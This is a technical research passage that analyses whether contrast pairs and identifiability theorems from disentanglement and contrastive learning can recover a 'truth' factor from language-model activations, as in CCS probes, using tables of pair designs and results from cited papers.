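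### Checking the assumptions

Contrast pairs change truth by definition, so truth is never in the shared set, and $P(S \cap S' = \{\tau\}) = 0$. Combining contrast designs doesn't help, because they all change $\tau$. None of them includes a pair whose statements share a truth value, such as "7 is odd" and "7 is not even".

Suppose a dataset mixes three pair designs in equal numbers. Pairs made by inserting "not" share $b$, those made by swapping the predicate share $p$, and those made by denying the complement share $\tau$. If these three signs are the only factors, every pair changes exactly two of them, so $k$ is fixed and known. The probability that two random pairs each share only $b$ is $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac19$, and the same holds for $p$ and $\tau$. The overlap condition now holds for all three signs.

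Two other assumptions still fail whichever pairs are chosen. The first is that the three signs are independent. Independent signs would produce eight combinations, but $\tau = b \cdot p$ allows only four. In a balanced dataset, any two of the signs are independent, but together they determine the third.

The second is continuity. The signs take only two values, so smoothness is not defined for functions of them. The proof also requires a redrawn factor to differ from its old value with probability one, but a fresh draw of a fair sign repeats the old value half the time. Contrast pairs avoid this repetition because they reverse signs on purpose.

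The encoding's invertibility is harder to judge. It requires every factor to be recoverable from the activation that the probe reads. Doan and colleagues had little success isolating polarity at the end of the prompt in Qwen3-8B. The activation there may no longer contain polarity, or their method may have failed to find it.

| Assumption | Inserted "not" only; factors $b, p, \tau$ | Three designs mixed; factors $b, p, \tau$ | Inserted "not" and swapped predicate; factors $b, p$ |
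|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | fails | fails | holds if the data are balanced |
| Continuous factors | fails | fails | fails |
| Fixed, known $k$ | holds, $k=2$ | holds, $k=2$ | holds, $k=1$ |
| Every factor a sole overlap | only $b$ | holds | holds |
| Activation retains every factor | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain |

The last column leaves truth off the list of factors. We explain why below, when we look at which kind of dependence causes problems.

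### Dependent factors

Factors in real data are rarely independent. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of foot length and body height. They prove that if the true factors are correlated, a model that assumes independent factors can match the data perfectly only by mixing the true ones. The proof requires a smooth invertible map between the true factors and the model's, so it does not literally cover a sign that two other signs determine.

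Träuble and colleagues confirmed the problem in experiments on single images. When object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated in Shapes3D, the entanglement score for those two factors was 0.38, against a median of 0.09 for uncorrelated factors. Training on pairs largely removed this entanglement. They trained 360 models on pairs that differed in one factor, sampling that factor's new value in a way that preserved the correlation. Many of the Shapes3D models reached a perfect disentanglement score, however strong the correlation.

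If two factors are only correlated, one can still change, even if only slightly, while the other stays fixed, but the rule $\tau = b \cdot p$ prevents this. Shu and colleagues' theorems allow dependent factors and discrete ones, but combining designs requires the possible values to be "zig-zag connected", a condition that captures this difference. It requires that any two possible states that differ only in factors from the sets $I$ and $J$ be connected by a path through possible states, where each step changes factors from only one of the sets.

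The three signs fail this test. The states $(b,p,\tau) = (+,+,+)$ and $(-,-,+)$ are both possible and differ in $b$ and $p$. Starting from the first, changing $b$ alone gives $(-,+,+)$ and changing $p$ alone gives $(+,-,+)$, and the rule forbids both. If $b$ and $p$ are the only factors, they pass the test, because all four states are possible and changing one sign at a time connects any two of them.

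### Treating truth as a product

Dropping $\tau$ therefore helps a good deal. If $b$ and $p$ were the only factors, inserted negations would give consistency for $b$, swapped predicates would give consistency for $p$, and the rules of Shu and colleagues would then fully disentangle both. Contrast pairs reverse the changed sign, whereas match pairing redraws it, but the argument still holds because only one factor changes and it has only one other value to check. Truth could then be recovered, up to sign, as the product of the two recovered signs. Their paper does not include this application, but it follows from their theorems and the definitions.

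The result does not guarantee a linear truth probe. No linear function of $b$ and $p$ has the sign of $b \cdot p$ in all four states, so a linear probe works only if the model also represents the product along some direction. Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction is evidence that some models represent it this way.

The choice of $b$ and $p$ as the basic factors is also open to question. Two signs can relabel the four states in 24 ways. The new signs are always two of $b$, $p$ and $\tau$, in either order and each possibly negated, which gives six ordered choices times four sign choices. Eight relabelings use $b$ and $p$, eight use $b$ and $\tau$, and eight use $p$ and $\tau$. In balanced data, all 24 fit single statements equally well.

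Pairs can narrow the choice if we assume that exactly one basic factor changes in each pair. The next table shows which choices satisfy this assumption.

| Pairs in the dataset | $b$ and $p$ | $b$ and $\tau$ | $p$ and $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted "not" | yes | yes | no |
| Inserted "not" and swapped predicate | yes | no | no |
| Inserted "not" and denied complement | no | yes | no |
| Swapped predicate and denied complement | no | no | yes |
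| All three | no | no | no |

Pairs made by inserting negations are enough to identify $b$ as one of the factors, but not to determine whether the other is polarity or truth. Adding a second design gives a unique answer, but that answer depends on the design chosen. The pairs therefore don't show which signs are basic to a language model. Two signs look basic because the experimenter varied them separately. This matters less than it might seem, since truth is either one of the recovered signs or their product.

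An unbalanced dataset might make it possible to identify the factors without pairs. Yeredor (2010), in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields*, studied independent two-valued sources mixed by "exclusive or", which is multiplication when the values are written as $\pm1$. He proved that the sources are identifiable, up to their order, exactly when none of them takes its two values equally often. Suppose 80% of statements are affirmative, independently of $b$. Then 80% of statements with a true base are true, compared with 20% of those with a false base. Truth and base truth are therefore dependent, so an analyst looking for independent factors would reject them as the two factors. If half the statements are affirmative, both figures are 50% and the dependence disappears.

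Contrast pairs always fail this condition because a dataset of answered questions contains as many "Yes" texts as "No" texts, so polarity is exactly balanced. Yeredor also assumed that the analyst observes the mixed bits directly. Activations allow many more ways of mixing, which can only make identification harder.

Having only two values does not alone prevent a factor from being identified. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also models the concepts behind next-token prediction as binary variables. In *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025), binary hidden variables are the easier case, and a key step of the proof can fail when the variables have more than two values. But that proof relies on restrictions on which hidden variables affect which observations, and no comparable restrictions are known for the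 coordinates of an activation. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) concludes, like the work on pairs, that identifying dependent factors in general requires an added constraint or some weak supervision.

### The factors that every pair shares

So far we have left out topic, which all of these designs share. Once we include it, every overlap between two shared sets contains topic, so no two sets overlap in $b$ alone or $p$ alone. The condition we met by mixing the designs therefore fails again.

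For example, let $s$ be $+1$ for questions about animals and $-1$ for all others, and replace $b$ with $s \cdot b$. Like $b$, the new sign stays the same when "not" is inserted and reverses when the predicate is swapped. Multiplying it by polarity gives $s \cdot \tau$, and the value that means "true" for statements about animals means "false" for all others. No pair from any of the three designs rules this out, because both statements in a pair belong to the same question and so have the same $s$. In the extreme case, $s$ could assign a separate sign to each question, and the recovered coordinate would then give no information about which statements are true.

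A continuous encoder cannot switch sign between topics if the topics form a continuum without gaps and every combination of $b$ and $p$ occurs throughout it. If statements about animals and statements about cities instead form separate clusters in activation space, a continuous encoder can have a different sign in each cluster. The continuity argument also doesn't cover shared properties that are themselves two-valued, such as a quoted speaker's opinion.

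Pairs that cross topics would supply the missing constraint. "Cats are mammals" and "The Sun is a star" have the same polarity and truth value but different topics, so pairing them rules out any $s$ that has different values for the two questions. But writing such a pair requires knowing that the two statements have the same truth value, and CCS was meant to work without that kind of knowledge. The alternative is to restrict the encoding. A linear probe, for instance, cannot assign signs to questions freely when there are many more questions than dimensions.

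## Testing the pairs against theorems that separate content from style

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues gives conditions for recovering every factor separately, one of which is that the two statements in some pairs have the same truth value. Other theorems separate the factors that every pair shares from those that may change within a pair, and recover the shared factors only as a group. Contrast pairs seem better suited to these theorems, because whoever builds the pairs keeps the same factors fixed each time.

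### Content, style and block-identifiability

The theorems come from research on image models that learn from unlabeled pictures. A common method crops or recolors a picture and trains a network to represent the altered copy and the original similarly. Researchers hope the representation will keep whatever the alteration doesn't change, such as the kind of object. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that it does under certain conditions.

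They divide the factors into content $c$, which is the same in both members of every pair, and style $s$, which may change. A single function $f$ produces both observations:

$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde x = f(c, \tilde s).$$

In each pair, a random subset of the style factors changes and the rest stay the same. Factors may depend on each other, and content may cause style. In one dataset, for example, hares tend to take on the color of their surroundings. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues assumes there is no such dependence.

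An encoder block-identifies the content $c$ if its output is $\hat c = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The output then contains all the information in $c$ and nothing else. The definition treats content as a unit, so if content consists of shape and size, an encoder that returns their sum and their difference has block-identified it.

### Three theorems and their proof

All three theorems make the same assumptions. The function $f$ must be smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. The factors must have a smooth probability density that is positive almost everywhere. The third assumption concerns changes in style. Each style factor must belong to some subset that changes with positive probability, and the new values of that subset must have a smooth density that is positive everywhere close to the old values. Small changes in every direction must therefore be possible. (The second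 and third theorems refer to a fourth condition, but the paper lists only three.)

The theorems differ in how the encoder is trained. Theorem 4.2 covers a generative model that has the right number of content factors and reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly. Theorem 4.3 covers a smooth, invertible encoder $g$ that minimises an alignment loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| g(x)_{1:n_c} - g(\tilde x)_{1:n_c} \big\|^2,$$

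where $n_c$ is the number of content factors. Without invertibility, an encoder could reach zero loss by giving the same output for every picture. Theorem 4.4 prevents this in another way, by rewarding outputs with high entropy, meaning outputs that spread evenly over their range. It is the closest of the three to common practice.

The proof has two main steps. The first shows that a perfectly trained encoder gives both members of a pair the same content coordinates with probability one, which is possible because the true content is the same in both. The second shows that these coordinates can't depend on style. Suppose one coordinate increases with some style factor when that factor is near 1. The coordinate would then differ between the members of a pair in which only that factor changes, say from 1.01 to 0.99. By continuity, it would also differ in all sufficiently similar pairs, and the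 third assumption gives those pairs a positive probability, which contradicts the first step. Theorem 4.4 also requires showing that outputs spread evenly over their range must preserve all of the content.

### Tests on synthetic data and images

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested Theorem 4.4 on synthetic data with five content factors and five style factors. They trained the encoder with InfoNCE, a loss that pulls the representations of a pair together and pushes those of unrelated observations apart. InfoNCE approximates the theorem's loss when there are many unrelated observations. The table shows $R^2$, the share of variance in the true factors explained by a regression on the learned representation.

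| Chance that a style factor changes | Dependence within blocks | Style depends on content | $R^2$, content | $R^2$, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | no | no | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | no | no | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | yes | no | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | yes | yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder recovered content in every setting, but the score for style rose from 0.07 to 0.80. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give two reasons. When content factors depend on each other, the encoder can store them in fewer than five coordinates, and it uses the rest for style. When style depends on content, an encoding of content alone predicts part of style. A high score for a factor therefore doesn't prove that the encoder represents that factor separately.

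The image test used rendered scenes, each containing one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a cow. The object's class should always count as content, because the alterations don't change it. But when color distortion was the only alteration, a classifier trained on the representation scored 0.42 for class. Small crops alone gave 0.14, which is chance for seven equally common classes. Combining crops with color distortion gave 0.97 for large crops and 1.00 for small ones.

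With small crops alone, the encoder recorded the background color, which scored 1.00, and almost nothing else. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the hidden factors directly and rendered the scene again, the score for class was always 1.00. They suggest that editing the image introduces additional shared features, which an encoder may record instead of class. With text, too, a factor that all pairs share could be missing from the learned representation if other shared factors are easier to record, and topic is probably easier than truth.

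### Where truth falls

The next table shows whether each of the three signs is content or style under each pair design described earlier. Content must be the same within every pair, so a sign that changes in only some pairs is still style.

| Pairs in the dataset | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Answered question, or inserted "not" | $b$, topic | $p$, $\tau$ |
| Swapped predicate | $p$, most of topic | $b$, $\tau$ |
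| Denied complement | $\tau$, topic | $b$, $p$ |
| All of these mixed | most of topic | $b$, $p$, $\tau$ |

Statement truth is style in every contrast design, and the theorems do not recover style. Mixing the designs helped meet the condition on overlapping shared sets, but it is harmful here because it removes all three signs from content.

For answered questions, CCS is meant to find out whether the answer to a question such as "Is the Sun a star?" is yes. That is the base truth $b$, which both texts share, so it is in the part of the representation that the theorems recover. Once $b$ is known, the experimenter can use $\tau = b \cdot p$ to work out which text is true, because they know which one says "Yes".

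But that part also contains everything else the two texts share, and block-identifiability does not separate base truth from the rest. Suppose each question quotes Alice's opinion $o$, so that content includes both base truth $b$ and $o$. As in the previous section, we can multiply base truth by a shared sign, so $b \cdot o$ and $o$ record the content as well as $b$ and $o$ do. The sign $b \cdot o$ indicates whether Alice is right. The pairs do not show whether a recorded sign is the answer to the question or Alice's accuracy.

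The theorems are still useful because they provide a representation without polarity. Someone with a few labeled questions could search it for $b$ with no risk of finding a detector for the word "Yes". The search would be smaller but still supervised.

The theorems may not apply to these pairs. They allow style to depend on content, so $\tau$ can depend on $b$. However, as with the earlier theorems, either $p$ or $\tau$ has to be dropped from the list of factors, and two-valued signs have no density. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume continuous factors even though their own image data include a discrete one, the object's class.

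### An exact reversal leaves certainty unchanged

We can avoid the problem of two-valued signs by treating truth as a matter of degree. Let $s$ be the model's signed confidence in a statement, positive if the model treats the statement as true and negative if it treats it as false, with magnitude equal to the degree of certainty. Suppose that negating the statement changes only the sign of $s$, so that $\tilde s = -s$.

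This violates the third assumption. If $s = 2$, the assumption requires new values such as 1.99 and 2.01 to be possible, but the only possible new value is $-2$. The second step of the proof relies on pairs with small changes, and a dataset of exact reversals has hardly any.

The conclusion of the theorem fails as well. Since $(-s)^2 = s^2$, the square of the confidence is the same in both members of every pair. Take one content factor $c$ and an encoder that returns

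$$\hat c = c + s^2, \qquad \hat s = s.$$

This encoder is smooth and invertible, because subtracting $\hat s^2$ from $\hat c$ gives back $c$. Its alignment loss is zero. With $c = 1$ and $s = 2$, for example, both statements give $\hat c = 5$. But $\hat c$ depends on $s$, so the encoder has not block-identified content. The conclusions of the other two theorems fail in the same way. A generative model with factors $c + s^2$ and $s$ fits the pairs perfectly. If $c$ and $s$ are independent and normally distributed, replacing $c + s^2$ by its rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, also gives a smooth encoder that minimises the loss in Theorem 4.4. Von Kügelgen and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their definitions.

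Certainty is shared, so it could reasonably count as content, but this requires dividing $s$ into its size, which is content, and its sign, which is style. The sign has only two values, so an exact reversal is enough because it covers the only other value. A coordinate that is the same on both sides therefore cannot depend on the sign alone.

Two factors that reverse together can still affect what a pair shares, because their product does not change. In answered questions, $p$ and $\tau$ always reverse together, and their product is the base truth $b$. The pair therefore shares $b$ for the same reason it shares $s^2$, the product of $s$ with itself.

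Real reversals are unlikely to be exact. If $\tilde s = -s + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise, $\tilde s$ can take any value and the third assumption holds. The theorem then excludes $s^2$, even though small noise barely changes it. For example, with $s = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the square falls from 4 to 3.61. The theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and in practice an encoder that mixes certainty into content might have a loss close to the minimum.

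### Views that differ by noise

Other theorems do not require any factor to stay exactly the same. Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, consider two recordings of one hidden state, such as two kinds of brain scan taken at the same time. In their simplest case, noise corrupts the factors before they reach the second recording:

$$x_1 = f_1(s), \qquad x_2 = f_2(g(s, n)).$$

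The $i$-th corrupted factor depends only on $s_i$ and its own noise $n_i$. The two recordings can mix the factors in completely different ways. Every factor may change somewhat, so there is no division into content and style. The factors must be independent, which von Kügelgen and colleagues do not require, but the theorem recovers each factor separately, up to order and an invertible relabelling of its values.

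The method trains a classifier to distinguish matching recordings from mismatched ones, which it can do only by using what matching recordings have in common. The main condition, called sufficiently distinct views, requires the distribution of the corrupted factors to vary richly enough with the original ones. The first and second derivatives of the log-density for each of the $D$ factors form a vector of length $2D$, and as the corrupted values vary, these vectors must include $2D$ that are linearly independent. Gaussian noise around the original value fails this condition because its second derivatives are constant, so the vectors span at most $D + 1$ dimensions, which is too few when there are two or more factors.

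If noise corrupts both recordings, the theorem recovers only the corrupted factors. Gresele and colleagues show that the original factors can be recovered, up to scale and shift, from infinitely many recordings if the noise is additive.

To apply this to answered questions, let $x_1$ be the activation of the "Yes" text and $x_2$ that of the "No" text, and treat the answer word as part of $f_1$ and $f_2$. The remaining factors, including $b$, are identical in the two texts, and there is no noise. Gresele and colleagues explain that their method cannot work in this case. If one recording determines the other, the density ratio that the classifier estimates is infinite for matching recordings and zero for mismatched ones, whatever the factors are.

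A different method would not help either. Let $a$ be any invertible remixing that preserves the distribution of the factors, such as the rotation of two normal factors described earlier. Replacing $s$ by $a(s)$, $f_1$ by $f_1 \circ a^{-1}$ and $f_2$ by $f_2 \circ a^{-1}$ gives exactly the same pairs. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are unrestricted, a noiseless second text therefore rules out none of the alternatives that already fit single texts.

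Contrast pairs can narrow the choice only if we know something about how the two encodings are related. We could use a single function for both texts and treat polarity as a factor, as in the model of von Kügelgen and colleagues. We could also add random variation, for instance by rewording one of the texts, but the theorem would require the rewording to disturb each factor separately.

### Factors that change by different amounts

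Altering an image rarely leaves some factors untouched while changing the others freely. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, therefore let every factor change, each to its own degree. In their model, the density of the second member's factors $z^+$, given those of the first, is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i (z_i^+ - z_i)^2\Big).$$

A factor with a large $\lambda_i$ hardly changes and resembles content, while one with a small $\lambda_i$ resembles style. The factors are evenly distributed over a sphere. Rusak and colleagues introduce a loss called AnInfoNCE, which learns the values of $\lambda_i$ along with the encoder. They prove that it recovers the factors up to rotations and reflections among those with equal $\lambda_i$, so it separates factors that change by different amounts. In a synthetic test with two levels of variability, ordinary InfoNCE lost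 the more variable factors almost completely, while AnInfoNCE recovered both groups.

This result does little for contrast pairs. Topic and base truth both stay the same within a pair, and polarity and statement truth both reverse, so the amount of change does not distinguish the two factors in either case. The model also assumes that a factor's most likely new value is close to its old one, whereas a reversal moves it to the opposite side. If a dataset mixed pairs that reverse truth with pairs that preserve it, the distribution of the new value of $s$ would have two peaks, at $s$ and $-s$. Rusak and colleagues also found some changes with two peaks when they applied standard alterations to images of handwritten digits, and they know of no theory that covers this case.

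Their results also show that keeping more information can lower accuracy on object class. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, AnInfoNCE raised the average accuracy of detecting which alterations had been made to an image from 74.4% to 79.3%, but accuracy on object class fell from 68.2% to 59.0%. On the rendered scenes of von Kügelgen and colleagues, both losses gave perfect accuracy on class when the pairs came from changing the hidden factors directly. With edited images, InfoNCE was still perfect, but AnInfoNCE reached only 84%. Rusak and colleagues attribute the trade-off mainly to editing changing the hidden factors in ways that don't match the theory's assumptions. Adding "not" also edits the observation, so its effect on the hidden factors could differ from what the theory assumes in the same way.

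Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, allow the factors to depend on each other and to have almost any distribution. The probability of a new value must fall with its distance from the old one, measured by

$$d(s, \tilde s) = \sum_i \left(\frac{|s_i - \tilde s_i|}{\sigma_i}\right)^{\beta}.$$

They prove that four common losses, with a small modification, then recover every factor up to order, scale and sign, even if all the factors change by the same amount. The exception is $\beta = 2$, because it resembles the normal distribution. In one test with ten correlated factors, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 99.9% with the true ones under modified InfoNCE, and 83.7% under another of the losses.

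The theorem requires the analyst to know the form of $d$ in advance, and it requires the possible states of the factors to form one connected region, which excludes two-valued signs. Reversals are also a problem because they make distant values more likely than nearby ones. If we changed the sign of the truth coordinate on one side of each pair before comparing the two sides, which is very similar to what CCS does, a reversal would look like no change.

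### From alignment to reversal

Alignment losses look for what stays equal within a pair, and CCS looks for what reverses. A change of scale shows how closely the two are related. Let $q = 2p(x) - 1$, where $p(x)$ is the probe's output on a text, so that $q$ runs from $-1$ for "false" to $+1$ for "true". The two losses are then

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \tfrac14 (q^+ + q^-)^2, \qquad L_{\text{alignment}} = \tfrac14 (q^+ - q^-)^2.$$

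The alignment loss and the CCS consistency loss differ only in one sign. A probe for certainty, which gives the same high output on both texts in a pair, has zero alignment loss but a large consistency loss. CCS therefore rejects $s^2$, which an alignment method would accept.

Let $a^+ = q^+$ and $a^- = -q^-$. The consistency loss becomes $\tfrac14(a^+ - a^-)^2$, which is an alignment loss for $a^+$ and $a^-$. Both are estimates of base truth, and the final CCS prediction combines them as $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14(a^+ + a^-)$.

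CCS is therefore an alignment method that uses its knowledge of which text says "Yes" to convert statement truth into base truth. It also has alignment's main weakness, because multiplying polarity by any other shared sign, such as Alice's opinion, can also give zero consistency loss.

A CCS probe also has one output, while the theorems assume as many outputs as there are content factors. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave their encoder too few coordinates, it learned a mixture of the content factors. With a single coordinate for five independent factors, the $R^2$ for content was about 0.2. Their encoder could learn any smooth function, and its objective rewarded spread-out outputs. A CCS probe is restricted to a linear function, and its confidence term favors outputs near 0 and 1. Alignment alone does not single out base truth, so if CCS does, the reason must be these restrictions or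 the way the model arranges its activations.

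## What difference vectors determine when concepts are linear

The theorems so far allow a model to mix its hidden factors in almost any smooth way. The rival accounts relied on this by letting an encoder add squared confidence to content, or swap the meanings of true and false from one topic to the next. A linear encoder can't do either. If the model also represents each concept along a fixed direction, subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels everything they share, leaving a difference that depends only on the concepts that changed.

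### Sparse shift autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, in the hope that each direction represents one concept. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to difference vectors. One of its examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three of the five concepts change, while the shape and the object stay the same. The method is trained on many such pairs, without labels for which concepts changed in each.

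Let $z$ contain the values of all the concepts, let $C$ be the change set of a pair, and let $V$ contain every concept that changes in at least one pair. The theory makes four assumptions:

1. Activations are linear in the concepts, so $\phi(x) = Az$, where each column of $A$ is the direction of one concept. The difference vector is then $A_V\delta$, where $\delta$ holds the changes in the concepts in $V$ and $A_V$ holds their directions.
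2. The directions in $A_V$ are linearly independent. A model may have more concepts than dimensions overall, but the concepts that change must not outnumber the dimensions.
3. The changes span the whole space of concepts in $V$, so no weighted sum of these concepts stays the same in every pair.
4. The changes are diverse. For a given change set, their sizes have a joint probability density, and the change sets satisfy a condition called support variability:

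$$\bigcup_{C \,:\, k \notin C} C = V \setminus \{k\} \quad \text{for every } k \in V.$$

In words, for any two concepts in $V$, some pairs change the first and leave the second alone.

Proposition 1 uses only the first three assumptions. Under these, an autoencoder with one coordinate per concept in $V$ can reconstruct the difference vectors perfectly and still recover the concepts only up to an invertible linear mixture. For example, one coordinate could mix truth and polarity equally. Proposition 2 adds the fourth assumption and requires that the encoder use no more nonzero coordinates, on average, than the number of concepts that changed. Each coordinate then measures the change in a single concept, up to order and scale, and adding the matching decoder direction to an activation changes only that concept.

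The proof compares how often coordinates are nonzero. A coordinate that mixes truth and polarity is nonzero whenever either changes, because changes that have a density have zero probability of cancelling exactly. Mixing therefore never makes the code sparser, and under support variability it makes the code less sparse. The concepts may be correlated, and support variability can hold even if all but one of them change in every pair.

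Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the coordinates' absolute values because counting nonzero coordinates makes training difficult. They tested the method on last-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and scored it by the mean correlation coefficient, the average correlation between concept labels and learned coordinates under the best matching. The table compares the method with GemmaScope, a set of sparse autoencoders trained on single activations, and with supervised linear probes.

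| Pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that change gender, language or both | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.856 |
| Words that change from English to French or to German | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.900 |

The advantage over GemmaScope is large only in the second row, where the two concepts are correlated. On a smaller model, Pythia-70M, the advantage almost disappeared even for correlated concepts (0.709 against 0.697 for an existing sparse autoencoder). The theory requires one coordinate per changing concept, but the main experiments used as many coordinates as the activation has dimensions, because nobody knows how many concepts change in real text. In a separate test on TruthfulQA, the score was 0.93 with the right number of coordinates and 0.69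 with too many.

Each TruthfulQA pair contains a true and a false answer to a question that many people answer wrongly. Joshi and colleagues list TruthfulQA as a dataset in which exactly one concept changes. With a single concept, support variability holds automatically. The score then measures how well a coordinate follows the labels. If true answers also tend to be more cautious, for example, we can't tell from the score whether the coordinate represents truth or caution.

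### Support variability for truth

In the word pairs, language could change while gender stayed the same. Statement truth can't change unless $b$ or $p$ also changes, because $\tau = b \cdot p$, but support variability doesn't require it to change alone. The table applies this condition to the earlier pair designs, treating $b$, $p$ and $\tau$ as separate linear concepts.

| Pairs in the dataset | Change sets | Support variability |
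|---|---|---|
| Inserted "not" | $\{p,\tau\}$ | fails for $p$ and $\tau$ |
| Inserted "not" and swapped predicate | $\{p,\tau\}$, $\{b,\tau\}$ | fails for $\tau$ |
| These two and denied complement | $\{p,\tau\}$, $\{b,\tau\}$, $\{b,p\}$ | holds |

With inserted negations alone, polarity and truth always change together, so these pairs cannot distinguish them. Adding swapped predicates lets $b$ and $p$ change separately, but every pair still changes $\tau$. The proof of Proposition 2 shows that the coordinates for $b$ and $p$ are then correct, but the third can be any weighted sum that includes $\tau$, such as $\tau + b - 2p$. This third coordinate is nonzero in every pair, as truth would be, so the limit on nonzero coordinates does not exclude it. Only pairs that keep truth fixed, such as "7 is odd" and "7 is not even", rule out these mixtures.

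Goyal, Daumé and colleagues prove a related result in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, with a stricter requirement on this point. They group prompts by the model's behavior. For each concept, there must be two groups such that changing that concept alone is necessary and sufficient to move some prompt from one group to the other. Statement truth cannot meet this requirement while $b$ and $p$ are also on the list of concepts.

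The other half of the fourth assumption fails even with all three designs, because signs change by $+2$ or $-2$, and Joshi and colleagues list changes with finitely many possible values as an example that violates it. This violation can make a wrong account sparser than the right one.

The three signs allow four kinds of statement: true affirmations, false affirmations, true denials and false denials. A rival account could instead use three coordinates that mark false affirmations, true denials and false denials, with all three zero for a true affirmation. Each coordinate is a linear function of $b$, $p$ and $\tau$ plus a constant, so the rival reconstructs every difference vector perfectly. A pair that includes a true affirmation changes one of the rival's coordinates, and any other pair changes two. In a balanced mixture of the three designs, half the pairs include a true affirmation, so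 the rival averages 1.5 nonzero coordinates per pair, while the account with $b$, $p$ and $\tau$ always uses 2. A search for the sparsest account would therefore choose one in which no coordinate is truth.

Degrees of confidence might solve this problem. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, model concepts as discrete variables but show that last-layer activations are approximately linear in the logarithms of the probabilities that the text gives to their values:

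$$\phi(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1 \mid x);\ \dots;\ \log p(z_\ell \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

A two-valued concept can then contribute a continuous quantity. Let $\ell_b$ be the model's log-odds that the base proposition is true. The text makes the polarity $p$ clear, so the log-odds that the statement is true are $p\,\ell_b$. Negation changes these log-odds by an amount that varies from question to question, although it always changes polarity by the same size.

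Suppose that activations are linear in these log-odds, that $\ell_b$ varies continuously, and that the dataset has equal numbers of the three designs, including some swapped-predicate pairs that are both denials. The change in $b$ is zero for all negation pairs, the change in $p$ is zero for all swapped-predicate pairs, and the change in $\tau$ is zero for all denied complements, so each is zero in a third of the dataset. Any weighted sum of two or more of these changes is zero less often. The correct account is then the sparsest, even though the changes in $b$ and $\tau$ within swapped-predicate pairs are always equal or opposite and so have no joint density. This argument goes beyond both papers and is fragile. If the model's confidence is similar on most questions, the changes cluster near a few values, and a method that limits absolute values may still choose the rival account. The theorem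 of Liu and colleagues also requires every concept to be almost certain given the text, which is questionable for facts the model hasn't learned.

Knowing which design produced each pair helps more than sparsity does. Difference vectors from inserted negations lie in the plane spanned by the directions of $p$ and $\tau$, and those from swapped predicates lie in the plane spanned by the directions of $b$ and $\tau$. If each set spans its plane and the three directions are linearly independent, the planes meet only along the direction of $\tau$. So the two designs together determine the direction in which truth moves the activation, but not how to read truth from an activation without interference from $b$ and $p$. This argument requires neither continuity nor a sparse code.

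### Concepts from filtered datasets

Linearity also helps when the data come as separate collections instead of pairs. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, define a basic concept as a direction $a$ in a hidden space, and its value for an observation as $a^\top z$. The function from hidden vectors to observations can be nonlinear, as long as it is differentiable and never gives two hidden vectors the same observation. One collection of data is unfiltered, with density $p(z)$. The others favor observations in which one or more concepts are close to chosen values. For a single concept and a chosen value $v$, the filtered density is proportional to

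$$p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(v - a^\top z)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

They prove that $n + 2$ collections are typically enough to recover $n$ concepts up to order, scale and a constant shift, however many other dimensions the hidden space has. Earlier theorems of this kind required about as many collections as hidden dimensions. The concepts must have linearly independent directions, and the chosen values must vary enough. For any two concepts, some collection must be filtered by the first but not the second, which resembles support variability. The analyst doesn't need to know which concepts each filter used. On synthetic data with two to four concepts, the recovered values had an $R^2$ between 0.94 and 0.99.

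To recover truth alone, three collections would be enough: an unfiltered one, one of mostly true statements and one of mostly false statements. Sorting the statements requires labels, however. Contrast pairs also provide three collections, namely the "Yes" texts, the "No" texts and the two together, but the filter in this case is polarity. If half the correct answers are "Yes", each side has as many true texts as false ones. Applied to these collections, the theorem would at best recover polarity, which the experimenter already knows. (Strictly, it doesn't apply, because it assumes that the hidden vector has a density.)

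Rajendran and colleagues also used their framework to explain inference-time intervention, a technique that adds a vector to a model's activations while it answers, to make the answers more truthful. The vector is the mean difference between the activations of true and false answers to the same questions. They argue that, in a diverse set of pairs, the true and false answers also differ in many other ways, but these differences vary from pair to pair and average out, so the mean points along the direction of truth. They assumed that the model already represents truth linearly, so the experiment does not test their theorem.

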